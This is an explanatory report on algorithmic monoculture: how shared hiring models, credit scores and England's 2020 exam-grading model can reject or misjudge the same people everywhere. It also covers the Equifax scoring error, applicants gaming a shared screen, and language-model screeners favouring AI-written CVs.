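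About 84% of people in the data applied only once, and fewer than 2% applied four times or more. Of these, 35,712 applied exactly four times, so the 10% represents about 3,600 people. Only 522 applied ten times, so the 4% is about 21 people. Independent decisions would have left about one of those 522 without a recommendation, so the excess is clear, but the true rate could easily be 3% or 6%.

Bommasani and colleagues counted positions rather than employers, so these figures don't quite measure rejection by every firm. The average employer had 11 positions, and the 1,746 positions used only 555 models, so the same model may have screened an applicant for several jobs at one company. An employer giving the same answer twice is hardly surprising or worrying, but it raises the observed rate. The paper does not report how much of the excess comes from such cases.

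The people who keep applying are also not a random sample, because applicants who are recommended more often are more likely to get a job and stop. Suppose screening for each position independently rejects half of the applicants, one recommendation in five leads to a job, and people stop applying once they have one. Of those who reach a tenth application, 0.25% will have been rejected all ten times, compared with 0.1% if nobody stopped applying. This effect is too small to explain a rate of 4%, but it probably contributes.

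Finally, "do not recommend" may not always have meant rejection. The researchers treat it as rejection because the average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read. They also cite research on smaller applicant pools, in which people ranked in the bottom half still reached the shortlist 18–31% of the time. If applicants with a negative recommendation had an 18% chance of being shortlisted for each position, and recruiters decided independently, someone with ten negative recommendations would have an 86% chance of reaching at least one shortlist.

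### Scoring the same people with 495 models

Bommasani and colleagues drew 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to score each of them with 495 of its models, including models for jobs they had never applied for. The same experiment would be impractical with human recruiters. Because pymetrics had changed its systems over the years, it could produce results for only 939 of the applicants.

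The least successful applicant in the sample got recommendations from 52 of the models, or 11%. So pymetrics had not shut anyone in the sample out of every job it screened for, even though its models all used the same kind of gameplay data.

Nobody applies for hundreds of jobs in every field and country, so the researchers built a more realistic set of models for each applicant, based on what similar people had applied for. If Ann had applied only to a position that used model A, and Ben to positions that used A and B, they added B to Ann's set. This increased the average number of models per applicant from 1.23 to 145. The researchers then repeatedly drew a given number of models from each applicant's set and counted how many applicants failed with every model drawn for them.

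In the simulation, the rate of systemic rejection first fell below 0.1% at 25 models, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent. The extra systemic rejection can't come from applicants being screened by the same model several times, because each draw used different models. It also can't come from unsuccessful people applying more often, because the researchers set the number of applications. The simulation therefore provides better evidence than the historical records do that different pymetrics models tend to reject the same people.

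The figure of 25 is an average over all applicants, so a particular person could send that many applications and get no recommendation. The applicant with only 52 recommendations would have about a 6% chance of this if the 25 applications went to models chosen at random from the 495. A recommendation only put an applicant in front of a human recruiter, so getting an interview would usually take more applications.

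Lichtenberg writes that someone who applies to two pymetrics clients gets the same score twice, but that is true only if both clients use the same model.

### Whether differences between applicants could explain the excess

Differences in applicants' strength can by themselves produce an excess over the baseline, as in the earlier example of ten firms that judge separately. Moderate differences are enough to produce an excess as large as the one in the simulation.

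Suppose every position decides separately, but each applicant has a personal rejection rate. These rates average 50%, and about two thirds of applicants have one between 33% and 67%. (The calculation uses a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 4.) Systemic rejection would then be as follows:

| | 4 applications | 10 applications | 25 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions, all applicants have the same chance | 6.3% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
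| Separate decisions, applicants' chances differ | 10.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Pymetrics records | 10% | 4% | – |
| Pymetrics simulation | – | – | just under 0.1% |
| One model for every position | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With these differences between applicants, systemic rejection would first fall below 0.1% at 25 applications, the same number as in the simulation, even though no two positions in the example share anything. The example's rate at ten applications is below the 4% in the records, but the records also include people who were screened by the same model more than once and people who kept applying because they had failed.

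The calculation doesn't show whether the rejected applicants were less able. Applicants' chances might differ because the games measure something that matters in most jobs, because most of the models reward a habit of play that is irrelevant to the work, or because someone played badly once and pymetrics reused the result for 330 days. In the last two cases, firms would turn away capable applicants for no good reason. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models identified suitable ones. Their finding of homogeneous outcomes therefore shows that the models agree, but not that they make the same mistakes.

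### The comparison with invented applicants

The researchers answer the objection about differences between applicants. If such differences routinely pushed systemic rejection above the baseline, they should also do so where firms don't share a vendor. The researchers therefore calculated the rates for an experiment reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US employers and recorded which ones led to a call or message. Only some of the employers used algorithms, and they probably had different vendors.

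There was no sign of an excess. Among invented applicants with four applications, 28.9% heard from nobody, compared with a baseline of 33.3%. The figures were 3.2% and 6.4% with ten applications, and 0.5% and 0.4% with twenty. The remaining differences were consistent with chance. Bommasani and colleagues infer that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to screening by a single provider.

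But the experiment was designed to remove most differences between applicants. Kline and colleagues randomly assigned characteristics to the applications to isolate the effect of race, sex and other traits, and most of those traits made little difference. Neither an associate degree nor membership of an academic, political or LGBTQ+ club had a statistically significant effect on contact rates, according to *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. Bommasani and colleagues themselves note that the remaining details were chosen to make the résumés equally appealing.

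Race mattered, but the 2.1-percentage-point gap has almost no effect on systemic rejection. If every employer had exactly this gap, the share of applicants who heard from no employer after ten applications would rise from 6.43% to 6.48%. But the gap varied between employers, and in their 2021 working paper, Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants. This variation makes it even less likely that the same people would be rejected everywhere.

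The experiment would probably have matched the baseline even if all 108 employers had the same preferences, because its applicants differed so little from one another. Real applicants to pymetrics clients could differ in everything the games measured.

Kline and colleagues had generally not sent an identical résumé to several positions, so in their 2026 study Bommasani and colleagues treated the invented applications as one person's if they matched on name, race, sex, age group and a few other traits, such as club membership. Other details, including the home address, could differ. If one employer liked a detail missing from the version another employer received, their decisions would look more independent than they were. Also, only 124 of these constructed applicants had ten applications, and about four of them heard from nobody, so a modest excess of such applicants would have been easy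 to miss.

Kim and colleagues found the excess with language models from five companies, and Toups and colleagues found it with rival commercial systems, which is further evidence that it is not limited to a single provider. A shared vendor may well make the excess larger, especially when the vendor reuses one session of gameplay, but the comparison with invented applicants cannot show by how much.

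A fairer comparison would follow real people who apply both to firms that share a vendor and to firms that don't. No such dataset is public, and Bommasani and colleagues know of no practical way to get equivalent data from other vendors. They also caution that results from game-based tests may not apply to résumé-screening tools. The records end in 2022, before employers could use today's language models for screening.

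Employers could find out how many good applicants a screening model turns away. In her interview with Smith, Bana recommends that employers regularly let a random subset of applicants past the first stage and see how they do. If several clients of one vendor did this and combined their results, they could check how applicants whom every model had rejected performed in interviews and, if hired, at work.

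## Credit scores that most lenders share

Employers rarely disclose which screening model they use, but nearly all US lenders openly rely on shared credit scores, a practice that has lasted for decades. A credit score turns a person's borrowing record into a number, and thousands of lenders apply cutoffs to that number or use it to set interest rates.

### Three bureaus, one score and two mortgage buyers

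Credit bureaus collect lenders' reports on whether customers pay on time. They began as local services for shopkeepers, and most eventually merged into three national companies: Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. In 1989 the company now called FICO introduced a general score that ranked people by how likely they were to fall seriously behind on a debt. The score depends mainly on missed payments, how much of their available credit people use, and the number, age and variety of their accounts. It doesn't include income or race.

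Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac made the FICO score nearly compulsory for mortgages. These two companies, which the US government has controlled since 2008, buy mortgages from lenders and turn them into securities for investors. Lenders can use the money from these sales to make new loans, but the mortgages they sell have to meet the two companies' rules. Both companies have relied on Classic FICO, a group of older versions of the score, since the late 1990s, according to *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (2026), a report that FICO commissioned from the actuarial firm Milliman.

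Each company also supplies underwriting software, called Desktop Underwriter at Fannie Mae and Loan Product Advisor at Freddie Mac. The lender enters the applicant's income, debts, bureau files and property details, and the software reports whether the company would buy the loan. Fannie Mae long required a credit score of at least 620, but in November 2025 it dropped this minimum for loans that go through its software, which assesses the bureau files itself.

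*How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) linked US mortgages to data on 6,954 lenders. A lender can add its own stricter rules or keep an unusual loan on its books, but any lender that wants to sell its loans starts from the same three credit bureaus and two programs.

### One wrong file at several lenders

Suppose Dana's three credit files are correct and give her scores of 735, 728 and 741. Mortgage lenders normally use the middle score, 735. A debt collector then reports a stranger's unpaid bill under her name.

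| | Bureau 1 | Bureau 2 | Bureau 3 | Score lenders use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct files | 735 | 728 | 741 | 735 |
| Error at one bureau | 640 | 728 | 741 | 728 |
| Error at two bureaus | 640 | 632 | 741 | 640 |

If the error reaches only one bureau, the middle score barely changes. If it reaches two, a bank that requires 660, a credit union that requires 680 and an online lender that requires 700 all refuse her. For a car loan, lenders often buy just one bureau's file, so an error at one bureau can cause some lenders, but not others, to reject her application.

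Sharing also makes the mistake easier to fix. If Dana gets the two files corrected, every lender will see a score of 735 the next time she applies. If ten lenders kept separate records, each with its own errors, she would have to find and dispute each error separately.

Luis has always paid his rent on time, but his only credit account is a card he opened four months ago. Classic FICO requires an account at least six months old, so no lender can get a classic FICO score for him. A lender could check his rent receipts by hand, but that takes time, and many won't do it.

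Errors like Dana's are fairly common, though most do little damage. In a study published in 2013, the US Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 consumers review their files from all three bureaus with expert help. About a quarter found a possible error that could affect their score, and a fifth got at least one file changed after disputing it. About 5% had errors serious enough that they might have paid more for a loan. The study counted people with an error at even one bureau, so the middle-score rule would have protected some of them when they applied for a mortgage.

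### Noisier scores for minority and low-income borrowers

A credit file can be free of errors and still contain little information about the borrower. Blattner and Nelson used TransUnion records on 50 million people from 2009 to 2017 to test how well VantageScore 3.0 predicts default for different groups. The three credit bureaus own VantageScore's developer, a rival of FICO.

Lenders never learn whether the people they refuse would have repaid. Blattner and Nelson therefore checked whether approved and rejected mortgage applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, in the following two years. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who later defaults has a worse score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 7% lower for minority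 applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

Blattner and Nelson found that the content of the credit files explained about half of the gap. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. They also tested whether the scoring formula fit minority and low-income borrowers badly because it was trained mostly on other people's data. They built their own models from the same bureau data, trained separate models for each group, and gave minority and low-income borrowers more weight in training, but none of this noticeably narrowed the gap.

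In the lending model that Blattner and Nelson then fitted to the data, the random error in minority applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores. A sensible lender gives a noisier score less weight and assumes the applicant is closer to average than the score suggests. For example, if a lender with no other information would move its estimate halfway from the average towards an ordinary score, it would move only 17% of the way towards one with 2.2 times the error. Reliable borrowers with noisy scores therefore find it hard to show any lender that they are reliable.

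Blattner and Nelson estimate that making minority applicants' credit scores as precise as everyone else's would raise their approval rate by 8 percentage points, closing about half the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of the increase would come from approving people who are now refused but whom a fully informed lender would accept. The gap would narrow less for low-income applicants.

The noise may also perpetuate itself, because someone whom every lender refuses cannot build a credit record. If even one lender approves them, the loan creates a record that all the others can see. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025), in *Credit Access in the United States*, found that Black adults and people from low-income families already had significantly lower scores by age 25, and that the differences lasted throughout adulthood. This fits a self-perpetuating credit file, but lasting differences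 in income or family wealth could produce the same pattern.

Credit scores are not necessarily too low for disadvantaged groups as a whole. In *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, Horwich (2026) reports that scores appear to understate the risk of late payment for some groups, yet put members with perfect repayment records at a disadvantage. Both can be true if a group has a higher average risk and noisier scores. Blattner and Nelson's simulations also show that noise alone, without systematic bias against a group, can make the same score correspond to different default rates in different groups.

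### Whether another lender says yes

Blattner and Nelson count an applicant as rejected only if no new mortgage from any lender appears on the person's credit file in the three quarters after applying. In their main estimates, which use refinancing loans, about 35% of minority applicants got a loan, compared with over 50% of other applicants. But those counted as rejected include people who tried only one lender or changed their minds, so the figures don't show how many would have found a loan if lenders had used different scores.

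Information from outside the score seems to help. When Blattner and Nelson removed from their model everything lenders know besides the score, such as an applicant's income and home equity, the gap between groups in mistaken refusals widened. Upstart, an online lender whose model also uses education and work history, reported to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2019 that it approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would. The comparison is Upstart's own and doesn't show how many of the extra applicants other lenders had refused.

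### The mortgage market opens to VantageScore 4.0

The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, approved VantageScore 4.0 as an alternative to Classic FICO in July 2025. A pilot for up to 50 lenders began on 1 May 2026. According to *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately* (Once, 2026), by 31 August lenders had used the new score for more than 9% of the mortgages that the two companies had turned into securities since the pilot began. On 4 September the agency's director, Bill Pulte, opened the score to all lenders. His stated reason was FICO's pricing power, not a wish for a second assessment of borrowers, and he complained that FICO had raised the price of a score by 1,800% since 2020.

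The early growth in VantageScore 4.0's use came largely from two big lenders, United Wholesale Mortgage and Rocket. By mid-August each was using it for over 30% of the loans it sent to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (Finkelstein, 2026, *UWM, Rocket drive early VantageScore 4.0 adoption, others lag*). By early October the three largest lenders all offered it. In September, 37% of the applications in Fannie Mae's software included the new score (Bolivar, 2026, *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*).

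*VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026) gives the latest figure, which dates from 29 November. It is lower than the 37%, probably because loans take time to reach investors and an application can include both scores. The agency has also approved a third score, FICO 10T, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were not yet accepting it in late September, according to *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore* (Sinnock, 2026). Classic FICO therefore remains the main score for mortgages, but it is no longer the only one in use.

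Pulte is also considering letting lenders use two bureaus' files instead of three. Finkelstein (2026) reports in *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge debate heats up* that analysts at Bank of America Securities found the change raises scores under either model. But it could weaken the protection Dana got from the middle score. If lenders averaged two scores and one of the files contained the error, her score would fall to 684 or 691.

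### Two scores from the same files

Milliman's *Cracking the tape* (2024) compares Classic FICO with VantageScore 4.0 on 4.07 million mortgages from 2011 to 2023. The two scores had a correlation of 0.73. Suppose all applicants' scores had this correlation and followed a bell curve, and two lenders each refused the lowest-scoring fifth. If both lenders used the same score, 20% of applicants would be refused by both. If one used Classic FICO and the other used VantageScore 4.0, about 12% would be, compared with 4% if the scores were unrelated.

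The true overlap is probably larger. Milliman's sample contains only loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought, so very few of the borrowers had a Classic FICO score below 620. Leaving out the weakest applicants usually lowers a correlation.

Some of the overlap reflects accuracy, so a better test of independence is whether each score helps predict default among borrowers with similar scores on the other. Milliman found that among borrowers in the same Classic FICO range, those with higher VantageScores defaulted less often. The same was true of Classic FICO scores among borrowers in the same VantageScore range.

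But neither score can correct a mistake in the file. FICO states that FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 have access to exactly the same bureau sources. Blattner and Nelson built their own models from TransUnion data, and the best one had a correlation of 0.76 with VantageScore 3.0 and was also less accurate for minority and low-income applicants. A second score is therefore a partly independent assessment of the same evidence. It could help someone whose record one formula weighs badly, but it would not remove the stranger's debt from Dana's files.

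For people like Luis the change could be larger. VantageScore 4.0 can score about 33 million more adults than either FICO model, nearly 5 million of whom are "mortgage-ready", according to figures reported by Once. It can also use rent and utility payments. But a score based on a very short record is likely to be noisy, so people who gain a score may still be judged inaccurately.

The two scores aren't interchangeable either. Milliman found that borrowers with VantageScores above 740 defaulted about 41% more often than borrowers with Classic FICO scores above 740, or 17% more often with the pandemic period excluded. A cutoff in that range is therefore more lenient under VantageScore. If lenders can choose whichever score gets a borrower better terms, the higher one will tend to count, as it does in Peng and Garg's polyculture. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac may eventually have to raise their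 standards to compensate.

### Whether the number of loans is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan apply their fixed-places argument to lending. They argue that, to a first approximation, creditors have a certain amount of money to lend and each borrower can take on only so much debt, so a shared score shouldn't leave more people without credit.

The approximation is less accurate for loans than for jobs. A lender that sells its mortgages can lend the same money again, so a good applicant need not displace anyone. Lenders can also choose to lend more. US regulators periodically examine whether banks serve poorer neighbourhoods, and Blattner and Nelson found that banks made more refinancing loans there shortly before an examination. The number of loans each bank could make was therefore evidently not fixed. Total lending across all banks may have risen by less, since some of those borrowers might otherwise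 have gone to a rival.

If the supply of loans can grow and cutoffs don't change, fewer people go without a loan when lenders use separate scores than when they share one. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants would repay and 200 would default, and a score passes 90% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would default. Two lenders that share the score approve the same 780 people. If they use equally accurate scores with independent errors, 894 people pass at least one.

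| | Would repay | Would default | Total with a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared score | 720 | 60 | 780 |
| Two independent scores | 792 | 102 | 894 |

But 42 of the 114 extra borrowers default. If a default costs 40% of the loan, as Blattner and Nelson assume, each of the other 72 loans would have to earn more than 23% of its value to cover the losses. Mortgages don't earn that much, so lenders would raise their cutoffs or charge more.

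Lenders tend to set the cutoff where the riskiest approved loan just breaks even, rather than approving a fixed number of loans. Better information can increase the number of loans, as Blattner and Nelson estimate it would for minority applicants. Separate scores provide more information in total, but each lender sees only its own score and attracts some of the bad risks that others have turned away. Whether a shared score leaves more people without credit depends on which of these effects is larger. Hedden and Raghavan's argument works best when funds are scarce, such as in a credit crunch.

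### Shared predictions and the price of a loan

A shared model can also affect what people pay. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) models two firms that sell the same product and use algorithms to decide which customers get a discount.

Suppose three quarters of customers would pay a high price, which earns the seller 3, and the rest would pay only a low price, which earns 1. Each firm predicts with 80% accuracy which kind of customer it faces and sets its price accordingly. Customers take the cheaper offer if they can afford it.

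| | Independent errors | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Customers willing to pay more who get two high offers | 64% | 80% |
| Other customers whom both firms price out | 4% | 20% |
| Each firm's average profit per customer | 0.975 | 1.075 |

When one firm fails to offer a discount, a rival may undercut it if the two firms' predictions are independent, but never if they are the same. Jo and colleagues prove that customers are always worse off as the firms' errors become more correlated, provided both firms follow their predictions. The firms gain only if customers are sensitive enough to price. In this example, they gain unless customers who could pay either price choose the more expensive offer more than about 42% of the time.

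Firms may prefer a worse model if their rival uses it too. If the prices and mix of customers stay the same, but 10% of those who could pay either price choose the more expensive offer, two firms would rather share a model that is right 60% of the time than have separate ones that are right 72% of the time. Jo and colleagues also simulated two firms that used Census data from California to predict who earned over $50,000. In some cases, both firms earned more with a simpler, less accurate type of model because it made their errors more alike. US antitrust law generally allows rivals to adopt the same model if each chooses it because it is the best, but Jo and colleagues argue that deliberately choosing a worse one to match a competitor could be evidence of collusion.

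The result applies only partly to loans. In the model, every customer costs the same to serve, and the algorithm predicts what the customer is willing to pay. A credit score predicts default, which costs the lender money, so charging a riskier borrower a higher rate may not be overcharging. But if a shared score makes a safe borrower look risky, no lender has a reason to offer a better rate, much as no firm in the model offers the missing discount.

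Sharing can also strengthen competition between lenders. If their scores differ, the lender with the lowest offer has often underestimated the risk, so cautious lenders charge more to protect themselves. A shared score reduces that danger. Shared credit files also let a new lender compete for borrowers whose records would otherwise be available only to their current bank. Jo and colleagues don't model either effect, and they present their result as a possibility rather than an estimate for any real market.

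Part of a mortgage's price comes from fees that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac set by score band, so lenders face the same fee for the same score and loan. A second score can put a borrower in a different band. Alex Elezaj, an executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, told Once's publication that a borrower who moves to a better band under VantageScore might save half a percentage point of the loan, or $1,500 on a $300,000 loan. A lender that offers only Classic FICO could lose that borrower to one that offers both.

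## When a shared scoring system fails or is gamed

Critics often compare algorithmic monoculture to planting a single crop, because one disease can destroy the whole harvest. The simplest such failure is an outage. If a vendor's servers stop working, none of its clients can screen anyone, but everyone notices at once and the applications can usually wait. Wrong scores are more dangerous because they look like correct ones. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that a single system may still make some problems easier to detect and eliminate, since every outcome depends on one ranking. With many systems, outcomes also depend on how the rankings interact and on the order in which firms hire.

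### Three weeks of wrong credit scores

On 17 March 2022, the credit bureau Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores. As a result, some scoring models used a fixed date instead of the current one, according to a *Consent Order* (2025) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) gives two examples of inputs this could distort: the age of a person's oldest account and the number of credit inquiries in the past month. The credit files were correct, but formulas such as FICO's produced wrong scores because their inputs were wrong. The CFPB found that Equifax had put test code into live use.

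Equifax began to investigate on 22 March, made a partial fix on 6 April and finished the repair on 8 April, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement with the company. The settlement doesn't explain what prompted the investigation. Lenders first heard about the fault around 20 May, six weeks after the repair. In early August, three members of Congress complained in a U.S. Senate letter (2022) that Equifax had still not alerted the people affected.

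The fault changed about 12% of the scores issued from Equifax data in that period, according to Fannie Mae's *Equifax Coding Error*. Most of the changes were small. National Mortgage Professional's source said under 9% of mortgage scores from the server moved by up to 10 points, under 3% by 11 to 20 points and under 1% by more than 20. In all, Equifax sent lenders and other companies a wrong score or input for about 4 million people.

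The CFPB's order states that more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Equifax's *Credit Score Coding Issue Fixed* reports that fewer than 300,000 people's scores shifted by 25 points or more. If that figure includes shifts in both directions, up to about 160,000 people may have had scores at least 25 points too high.

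A wrong score matters most to someone near a cutoff. A lender that requires 660 could reject an applicant whose score fell from 670 to 645, while a fall from 820 to 795 would probably make no difference. The CFPB estimates only that thousands of people may have received worse terms.

Equifax paid Pennsylvania $485,000 and New York $725,000. National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* reports that the company also reimbursed dozens of lenders and insurers for correcting their customers' terms. The CFPB imposed a $15 million penalty, but its case summary, *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, shows that the penalty also covers Equifax's poor handling of credit file disputes.

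The largest payment is Equifax's $100 million class settlement, which a judge provisionally approved on 17 August 2026 (Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026)). The final hearing is on 22 January 2027 (ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026)). If all 4 million people claimed, each would get less than $25. Equifax denies breaking the law.

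### How much separate systems would have helped

As in Dana's case, using the middle of three scores partly protected mortgage applicants from an error at one bureau. Borrowers with only two scores had less protection because lenders use the lower one (Fannie Mae, 2022). If Equifax wrongly cut a borrower's score from 705 to 680 and the only other score was 700, the lender would use 680. A car lender that bought only Equifax's file had no other score to offset the error.

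Using a different bureau would have helped more than using a different scoring formula, because Equifax also sold the incorrect inputs. Scores that other companies calculated from those inputs could therefore be wrong too.

If every lender had run its own system, there might have been just as many wrong scores in total, but an applicant whom one lender wrongly refused could probably have got a correct score from the next. Suppose any system has a 5% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If ten equally large lenders share one system, there is a 5% chance that all ten get wrong scores. If they use ten separate systems, there is a 40% chance that at least one develops a fault, but the same number of applicants get wrong scores on average.

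Sharing a scoring system made the damage easier to trace. Equifax simulated what the scores would have been without the fault, and the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) uses that analysis to define who can claim. If ten lenders had each had a fault in their own system, they would probably not have produced a comparable list. But a corrected score doesn't undo a lender's decision. Interest rates were rising in 2022, so an applicant who got a second chance in the summer could face a worse offer than they would have received in March with a correct score.

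In March 2022, a separate coding error at Equifax duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. While removing the duplicates, the company found 10,000 more that its systems had created since at least January 2020, according to the CFPB. A shared system can make errors easier to trace, but they can still go unnoticed for years if nobody checks for them.

### England's exam grades in 2020

Pupils in England usually take A-level exams at 18, and universities use the grades to decide whom to admit. The government cancelled the exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, describes the replacement in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Teachers submitted the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved, and ranked the pupils in each subject. A statistical model then predicted how many pupils at each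 school would get each grade in each subject. It used the school's past results, adjusted for how the 2020 pupils had done in earlier exams compared with previous pupils. Pupils received these grades in rank order.

Suppose 20 pupils take history at a school where, in the past, 10% got an A, 30% a B, 40% a C and 20% a D. If this year's group did no better in earlier exams than previous groups, the model gives 2 As, 6 Bs, 8 Cs and 4 Ds:

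| Grade | Who gets it from the teachers | Who gets it from the model |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ranks 1–5 | Ranks 1–2 |
| B | Ranks 6–13 | Ranks 3–8 |
| C | Ranks 14–18 | Ranks 9–16 |
| D | Ranks 19–20 | Ranks 17–20 |

Half the pupils drop a grade. The third-ranked pupil gets a B even if her work is outstanding, because so few earlier pupils at her school got an A.

Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades where a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, counting current and past entries, because no model could reliably predict results for such small groups. This helped pupils in small classes, which are more common in private schools, keep generous grades.

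Ofqual wanted all four exam boards to use the same method because some schools had graded more generously than others. Teachers' grades were also implausibly high overall, and would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 results, its predictions were within one grade for more than 90% of pupils in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. This test was lenient, because a university may reject an applicant for missing a single grade.

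The model lowered 39.1% of teachers' A-level grades and raised 2.26%, according to Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020). Still, 96.4% of grades ended up within one grade of the teachers' assessment. James Carr reported in Schools Week that poorer pupils' grades fell more than those of better-off pupils, though Ofqual found no evidence of bias. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that better-off pupils lost more at A and A*, while poorer pupils lost more at lower grades.

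Pupils received their results on 13 August. Four days later, after widespread protests, Ofqual stopped using the calculated grades as final results. Each pupil instead got the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's (FE News, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

The model had worked as designed, unlike Equifax's server. Nobody can know how many of the lowered grades were wrong, because the exams never took place. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that teachers' grades averaged about half a grade above earlier years' results, so many of the reductions probably brought grades closer to what pupils would have achieved. But a model that predicts a school's average correctly can still misgrade an exceptional pupil there.

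Separate models at the four exam boards would not have given such a pupil a second chance, because every university would still have seen the same grade in each subject. The teachers' grades had the same limitation, since a pupil with an unusually strict teacher would have taken a low grade to every university. The errors would have differed between universities only if each had assessed applicants itself, for example with its own test or interview. That would have been slow and expensive in the summer of 2020, but the third-ranked pupil could then have shown at least one university that she was better than her grade.

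Having one model did make the problem easy to see and reverse. Pupils throughout the country got their results on the same day, national statistics immediately showed how many grades the model had lowered, and one regulator could then replace them all. But this depended on having teachers' grades to compare with the model's and use in their place. A job applicant whom the same screening model rejects at ten firms usually has no such alternative assessment.

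Early warnings had not stopped the model's use. Before the results came out, *Ofqual’s Summer Symposium, Slide 12*, a commentary from the higher education think tank HEPI, warned that exam boards might overrule up to 30% of teachers' grades, using a model whose details were still obscure. By the time Ofqual changed course, universities had already made some decisions using the lower grades, so pupils whose grades were then raised weren't guaranteed their original places.

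### One model to aim at

Gaming a score means raising it without improving the quality it should measure. In a 2020 paper, Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled how applicants divide their effort among ways of improving their results. As Hedden and Raghavan summarise it, gaming works best when there is only one evaluation, because a trick raises one score a lot and does nothing for the others, while real improvement raises every score a little.

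Suppose an applicant has ten hours to prepare applications to ten firms. An hour spent on tricks raises the applicant's score on one model by 3 points, while an hour spent learning the work raises it on every model by 1 point.

| How the applicant spends ten hours | All firms share one model | Each firm has its own model |
|---|---|---|
| Tricks aimed at one model | 30 points at every firm | 30 points at one firm |
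| Learning the work | 10 points at every firm | 10 points at every firm |

If ten firms share a screening model, applicants make better use of their time by learning tricks to game it than by learning the work. An applicant who is 8 points below every cutoff does better by learning the work if each firm has its own model, because that gets them past all ten screens, while a trick gets them past only one.

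Hedden and Raghavan reply that an applicant can still pick one firm and game its model. In the example, someone who is 20 points short can't close the gap with ten hours of learning the work, but could pass one firm's screen by spending that time on tricks, and one job may be enough. Separate models therefore discourage gaming mainly among applicants who are close to the cutoff. They add that firms could share the average of all ten models' scores. An hour of tricks aimed at one model would then raise an applicant's score by only 0.3 points, compared with 1 point for an hour of learning.

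Having several targets can also favour people with more time and money. Hedden and Raghavan imagine that half of all colleges accept only the SAT and half only the ACT, the two main US admissions tests. A student with the time and money to prepare for both can compete in two separate pools. If every college accepts either test, students can choose the one that suits them, and preparing for both no longer gives access to more colleges.

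Hedden and Raghavan also consider the opposite worry, that a shared score leaves applicants too little influence over their results. If one firm's score passes directly to the next, an applicant can't learn from a rejection and do better. They think this scenario is a caricature, because a sensible model would respond to things people can change, such as their education. But pymetrics came close to this scenario by reusing one session of gameplay for later applications.

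### AI-written CVs and inconsistent scores

Recent tests of recruitment software suggest that some tricks work on more than one model, which would weaken the case for using separate models as a defence against gaming. For *Humanless Resources*, published in July 2026 by the campaign group Privacy International, investigators tested two products, Manatal and Talenteria. They posted ten identical advertisements for a technologist and sent the same CV to each under a different test identity. They then sent all ten copies to a single advertisement, and repeated the tests for a legal officer.

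Both products gave different scores to identical CVs. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide whether an applicant was interviewed or rejected.

The investigators also had ChatGPT write CVs using the language of the job descriptions. Both products tended to score these CVs higher than the human-written ones, even though only the human-written ones named specific employers or universities. Talenteria uses ChatGPT for initial screening, so it may have favoured ChatGPT's own style. But giving higher scores to CVs that use words from the job description could produce the same result, and the tests covered only two kinds of job.

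Controlled experiments have found that language models favour their own writing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang compared human-written résumés with AI-written versions while controlling for content quality. In simulated hiring across 24 occupations, applicants who used the same language model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who submitted human-written résumés.

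If most employers screen with the same language model, an applicant who writes a CV with that model gains an advantage at all of them. A mix of screening models would reduce that advantage if each model gave higher scores only to text in its own style. It would help much less if they all gave higher scores to AI-written text in general, which is plausible because language models' errors are strongly correlated.

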